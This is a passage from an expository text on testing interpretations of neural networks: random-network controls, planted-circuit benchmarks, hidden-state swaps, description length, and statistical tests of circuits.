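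The last control in the table is a control task. Suppose a probe identifies each word's part of speech with 95% accuracy. The analyst gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels, and tests it on new sentences containing those words. If accuracy is 93%, the probe can memorize words one by one, so the original 95% is little evidence of how the network represents grammar. If accuracy is 60%, the probe must be using something that words of the same class share. This guards against a probe that computes the answer itself, as nonlinear alignment maps did when they reached near-perfect interchange-intervention accuracy on untrained models. To show that training produced what the probe found, the analyst also has to run the probe on a random network, because words of the same class may still share something there, such as a common ending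 or typical neighbours.

Random networks are a weaker baseline when the input does not already contain the concept in a simple form. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries extracted meaningful structure much better from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is different because many of its concepts are rare and occur in particular words, so a sparse description of the words already resembles a list of concepts. A chess concept such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others, need not be rare, and recognizing it requires combining the positions of several pieces.

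## Tests with planted machines, interventions and new predictions

A trained network that beats its random counterpart has learned something, but we can't conclude from this that a description of what it learned is correct. The most direct way to check a method of describing networks is to try it on a network whose workings we already know.

### Networks with a known circuit

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known from the start. Miller and colleagues compared ablation methods on a transformer compiled this way. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled transformers look very different from trained ones. Most of a compiled transformer's weights and activations are zero, and its features never overlap.

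Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to contain the compiled circuits. They assigned each program variable to a component, such as an attention head. During training, they applied the interchange intervention, here used to build a network rather than test one, by swapping that component's activations between inputs. They penalized the transformer whenever its output differed from the program's output after the corresponding swap.

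Swapping only the assigned components can miss other components that affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and a network has three components a, b and c that each copy x. Its output is 3a + b − c + 2, and the analyst has assigned x to a. The network's output is always correct, and swapping a has exactly the predicted effect, so interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%. But swapping b alone also changes the output, even though the analyst's assignment places b outside the circuit. InterpBench adds a second penalty for influence from components outside the circuit.

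Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit-discovery methods on 16 of the benchmark's 86 transformers. ACDC, which removes connections and tests the effect of each removal, did significantly better than Subnetwork Probing, which learns which parts to mask. An earlier comparison on circuits found by hand had not shown which of the two was better. A method based on gradients did poorly, but a refined version did about as well as ACDC.

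Failure on a planted circuit is usually, but not always, evidence against a method. The simple gradient method may have done poorly partly because of how the circuits were planted. The gradients in these transformers were unusually small, perhaps because training continued until every swap gave the right answer.

Success on InterpBench is harder to carry over to ordinary networks. Each of its transformers is tiny and does one task, and training gave each variable its own component and suppressed the influence of everything else. In GPT-2, by contrast, Chen and colleagues found two nearly separate subgraphs that could each identify indirect objects. Every network in the benchmark also has a circuit to find, so the benchmark can't measure how often a method reports one where there is none. Even in these networks, the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation. Replacing the activations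 of components outside the planted circuits with their averages has no effect, but replacing some of them with zeros does.

After finding a circuit, researchers still have to explain what its parts do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do this by letting them run experiments on 84 planted circuits with 163 components. The best of four models chose the correct role label from five options for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always answering "mapper", the most common label. The models also wrote descriptions of the components, which had to be correct for the particular task, and the best average score for these was 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models' first hypotheses usually fitted their observations, and most failures came later, when the models had to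 design and run a test of the hypothesis.

### Swapping hidden states

Most networks have no known correct machine to compare against, but an analyst can still test an extracted machine directly. If the machine puts two histories u and v in the same state, replacing the network's hidden state after u with the one after v should not change any behavior the machine describes. To test this, the analyst runs the network on u, makes the replacement, and feeds in a continuation.

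A recurrent network's only memory is its hidden state, so after the swap the network does exactly what it would have done after v. If the analyst compares only outputs, the swap is therefore the same as the behavioural test of compression in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Also comparing the next cells tests closure directly, and needs only one further symbol.

The two versions can disagree. In the toy parity network with an extra boundary at 0.7, the hidden states 0.2 and 0.6 share a cell but move to different cells when the network reads a 0. Comparing cells reveals the misplaced boundary immediately, but comparing outputs never does, because both hidden states occur after an even number of 1s.

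Neither version detects a partition that satisfies closure but is finer than necessary. The four-state parity machine, for example, passes every swap within a state. To find its extra states, the analyst has to swap between states and check whether any continuation changes an output. Swapping 0.2 for 0.6 never changes an output, so the network's answers don't depend on the boundary between them.

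Jacobsson suggests checking rare or uncertain transitions by setting the network's state close to the centre of a cell and trying the possible inputs. This reaches parts of the cell that the network did not visit in any recorded run. It can also produce false alarms, because the network may never enter those parts on its own.

A stricter version swaps only the part of the hidden state that is supposed to carry the machine's state and leaves the rest as it was after u. This is an interchange intervention, and it tests the mapping as well as the machine. In a transformer, swapping the vector at one position is always partial in this sense, so a mismatch may come from the vectors stored at earlier positions rather than from a bad partition.

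### Predicting errors and unusual inputs

Swaps usually use the same kinds of input as the extraction. A harder test is whether the description predicts what the network does on other kinds of input, as Gao and colleagues' circuit did when it predicted mistakes on very long lists.

Jacobsson proposes marking the states of an extracted automaton in which the network makes errors, then following the transitions back to where the behaviour first went wrong. This works only if the automaton reproduces the network's errors.

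*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested prediction on 270 small transformers that judged strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. One required equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also required proper nesting. The rules gave different answers on the new test strings, such as ")(", which had equal numbers in an invalid order.

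On familiar strings, some attention heads separated violations, the positions at which closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones, from other positions. Transformers with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings. Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, which removed the pattern. Performance on the nesting rule got worse in transformers whose heads always attended to violations, but improved in transformers whose heads did so only if the string also ended in one. Heads of this second type were therefore associated with following the nesting rule even though their attention pattern hindered it.

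The ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new strings, so testing it only on familiar strings would have been misleading. Some one-layer transformers also judged the new strings by their first symbol alone, a rule that would have failed on half of the invalid strings in training. An automaton that reproduced their answers to familiar strings would not reveal this.

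In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a language model's individual answers were correct. In one task, the model had to say whether a price lay between two bounds, and the unfamiliar version replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. The researchers took the activations that carry a known causal variable from the unfamiliar input and put them into inputs the model had already answered correctly. If the model gave the same answer as it had to the unfamiliar input, that answer probably came from the usual mechanism and was more likely to be right. On unfamiliar inputs across five tasks, this method ranked right answers above wrong ones better than earlier methods, with an average improvement of 13.84% on a standard measure.

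Huang and colleagues conclude that causal features predict best, while Li and colleagues found good predictors that did not cause the predicted behaviour. I think these findings are compatible, because a feature that doesn't cause a behaviour can still indicate which of two rules a transformer has learned, provided someone has already checked many similar transformers, as Li and colleagues had. But judging a single answer from a single model requires some evidence about how the model produced it.

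Predicting the behavior of large models is still difficult. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting generalization failures a significant challenge for current methods. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposed a competition in which entrants examine a model that has solved an olympiad problem and predict whether it will also solve altered versions. In the paper's trial on an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe of the activations was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's accuracy varied by about 7.5 points between test sets, so it was barely better than guessing.

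### Counting bits

Testing predictions rules out some descriptions but usually leaves several, which we can rank by description length, shortest first. This length is the number of bits needed to write down the machine, the mapping from hidden states to machine states, and a list of the cases the machine gets wrong. A more complicated machine or mapping therefore ranks higher only if it shortens the list of errors by more bits than it adds to the rest of the description.

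This example again uses a network that has learned Tomita's fourth language (strings without 000) perfectly, and 1,000 random strings of length 50. Encoding an automaton with k states over two symbols takes about 2k·log₂k bits for the transitions and k bits for the accept-or-reject labels. If the automaton misclassifies e of the strings, encoding e takes 10 bits, and identifying those strings takes log₂ of the number of ways to choose e strings from 1,000.

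| Description of the 1,000 answers | Machine | Errors | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every answer | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One state, rejects everything (17 errors) | 1 | 131 | 132 |
| Five states, forbids 0000 (155 errors) | 28 | 627 | 655 |
| Four states, forbids 000 (no errors) | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The correct machine wins easily, even though the one-state machine has a fidelity of 98.3%. But the nearly correct rule still ranks below the trivial one, so counting bits does not correct for a poor choice of test strings. The result also depends on the amount of data. With only 100 strings and two errors, the one-state machine would win because its total would be 20 bits rather than 27.

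The table covers only outputs, so it leaves out the mapping. For the latch, the mapping is a single threshold, and any value in the middle 96% of the range will do, so specifying it takes less than a tenth of a bit. By contrast, a lookup table that assigns each of 1,000 hidden states to one of two machine states takes 1,000 bits, as many as listing the answers. Counting the mapping's bits deals with Chalmers's recorder, which could implement any machine with the right behaviour only because they were left out. The weights of a nonlinear alignment map count too, so a map with 10,000 weights at 8 bits each adds 80,000 bits.

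The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a similar test in *Real Patterns* (1991). For him, a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete listing, whether or not anyone has found that description. By this standard the one-state machine also captures a real pattern, since most long strings contain 000. Dennett accepts such cases, and allows that two people can choose different trade-offs between simplicity and error and both be tracking something real. His criterion therefore excludes patterns that exist only in the mapping, but doesn't pick out a single best description.

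Even the length of the shortest description depends on the code used to write it. The automaton that accepts exactly the strings aⁿbⁿ with n up to 10 has 22 states and takes about 218 bits to describe. In a language with a built-in counter, the same rule might take a tenth of that. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for large objects but not when the machines being compared take 20 or 30 bits.

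### Statistical tests of circuits

Description length compares explanations with each other. A statistical test asks whether a score could easily have arisen without the structure the explanation claims. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised five such tests for circuits. Three of them are demanding:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher.
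- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains are unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection matters more than removing a connection from a random path added to the circuit.

Shi and colleagues applied these to two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
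|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (naming a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 failed all the earlier tests, and about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit could be removed without making it less faithful. The circuits did better on the other two tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. Both were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The circuits therefore include connections that matter for the task, even if their published boundaries are wrong.

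A circuit can pass the equivalence test without being equivalent to the model, because the test ignores the size of the differences between their scores. A circuit that scores far above the model on half of the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass, while one that always scores slightly below it would fail. Having less data also makes the test easier to pass, since a circuit passes unless there is enough evidence against it. Suppose a circuit outscores the model on 75% of prompts, and the test tolerates anything from 40% to 60%. With 20 prompts, a simple binomial version of the test would let the circuit pass about 77% of the time. Shi and colleagues say they did not study this kind of error.

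*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the random control into a test that works for any method. The title refers to a 2009 study that scanned a dead salmon's brain and found activity related to human emotions because of a statistical oversight. The analyst applies the method to the trained network and to B randomized networks. If r of the randomized networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is (1 + r)/(B + 1). For example, if three of 100 randomized networks do so, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04.

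In one experiment, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomized versions of the model at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. A probe for the coordinates of places explained about 45% of the variation using only the token embeddings of Pythia-160M, and 38% after random layers were added on top. By the last layers, the probe explained clearly more of the variation in the trained model than in its randomized versions, so training had added some spatial information or at least preserved it better.

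With B randomized networks, the smallest p-value the test can give is 1/(B + 1), so 20 networks are enough to get below 0.05. An analyst who tests 12 layers and divides the threshold by 12 to correct for multiple tests needs at least 239 randomized networks. Adding more doesn't help to choose between explanations that fit equally well, because those can all beat the randomized networks. The paper instead recommends testing the explanations on more varied questions about the network, such as what happens under further interventions. If some explanation answers all of the questions exactly, each added question can rule out rival explanations but can't introduce new ones.

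### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

If many explanations fit one network, it may be easier to tell whether two networks work the same way than to say how they work. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call working the same way interpretive equivalence. Their test makes variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. It then checks whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network, allowing for any linear transformation. The score, called congruity, is 0 if a network always resembles its own variants more and 1 if it resembles the other network more just as often.

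Sun and Toneva calibrated the score on planted machines. They wrote six programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting. They then used Gupta and colleagues' technique to train 100 transformers for each program. Transformers with the same program had high congruity. The average was 0.43 between transformers with different sorting programs, and 0.01 between those that sort and those that count.

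They then studied indirect object identification, where earlier work had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. If this holds up, an analyst could study a small Pythia model and apply the result to one many times larger.

With this test, researchers do not have to choose between rival names for an algorithm, but they still have to make the other choices. They need a circuit to determine which components they may change, so a wrong circuit would produce variants that do not share the algorithm. In the comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia, models in the same family could have similar activations whatever algorithm they use, because they share their training data and much of their design. The planted machines are better evidence because the researchers varied the program and the architecture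 separately.

### Three small systems

The latch, the averager and the untrained map h' = 0.4h + 0.6x each have a single unit, so we can run several of these tests on them by hand. Each input is −1 or 1, chosen by a coin flip, and the output is the sign of h. The extracted machine has two states, positive and negative. For the latch and the untrained map, the state is the last input.

| Test | Latch | Averager | Untrained map |
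|---|---|---|---|
| Refine wherever closure fails | Stops at 2 states | Never stops | Stops at 2 states |
| Swap hidden states within a state, then feed one symbol | No output changes | About 23% of outputs change | No output changes |
| Move the boundary from 0 to 0.1 | No hidden state changes cell | About one in six changes cell | No hidden state changes cell |
| Feed ten inputs of 0, with noise of up to 0.01 at each step | Sign never changes | Sign can change if h starts within 0.19 of zero | Sign can always change |

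Swapping would miss most of the averager's failures if the partition were finer. With 100 equal cells, only about 1% of swaps within a cell would change the next output, and a small sample could easily include none of them. Refinement is the better test here because it keeps revealing new failures of closure.

The untrained map passes the tests in the first three rows as cleanly as the latch, but it fails the fourth because its hidden state shrinks by 60% on every 0 until the noise is larger than the signal. Someone who stopped at the third row might describe both systems as remembering the last nonzero input.

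That test worked only because somebody tried an input of 0, which did not occur in the strings used for extraction. A random control would also have signaled a problem, because it would have produced the same two-state machine from a network that had learned nothing. None of the four rows shows that training creates discrete states, because the latch was not trained either, and its weights were picked by hand.
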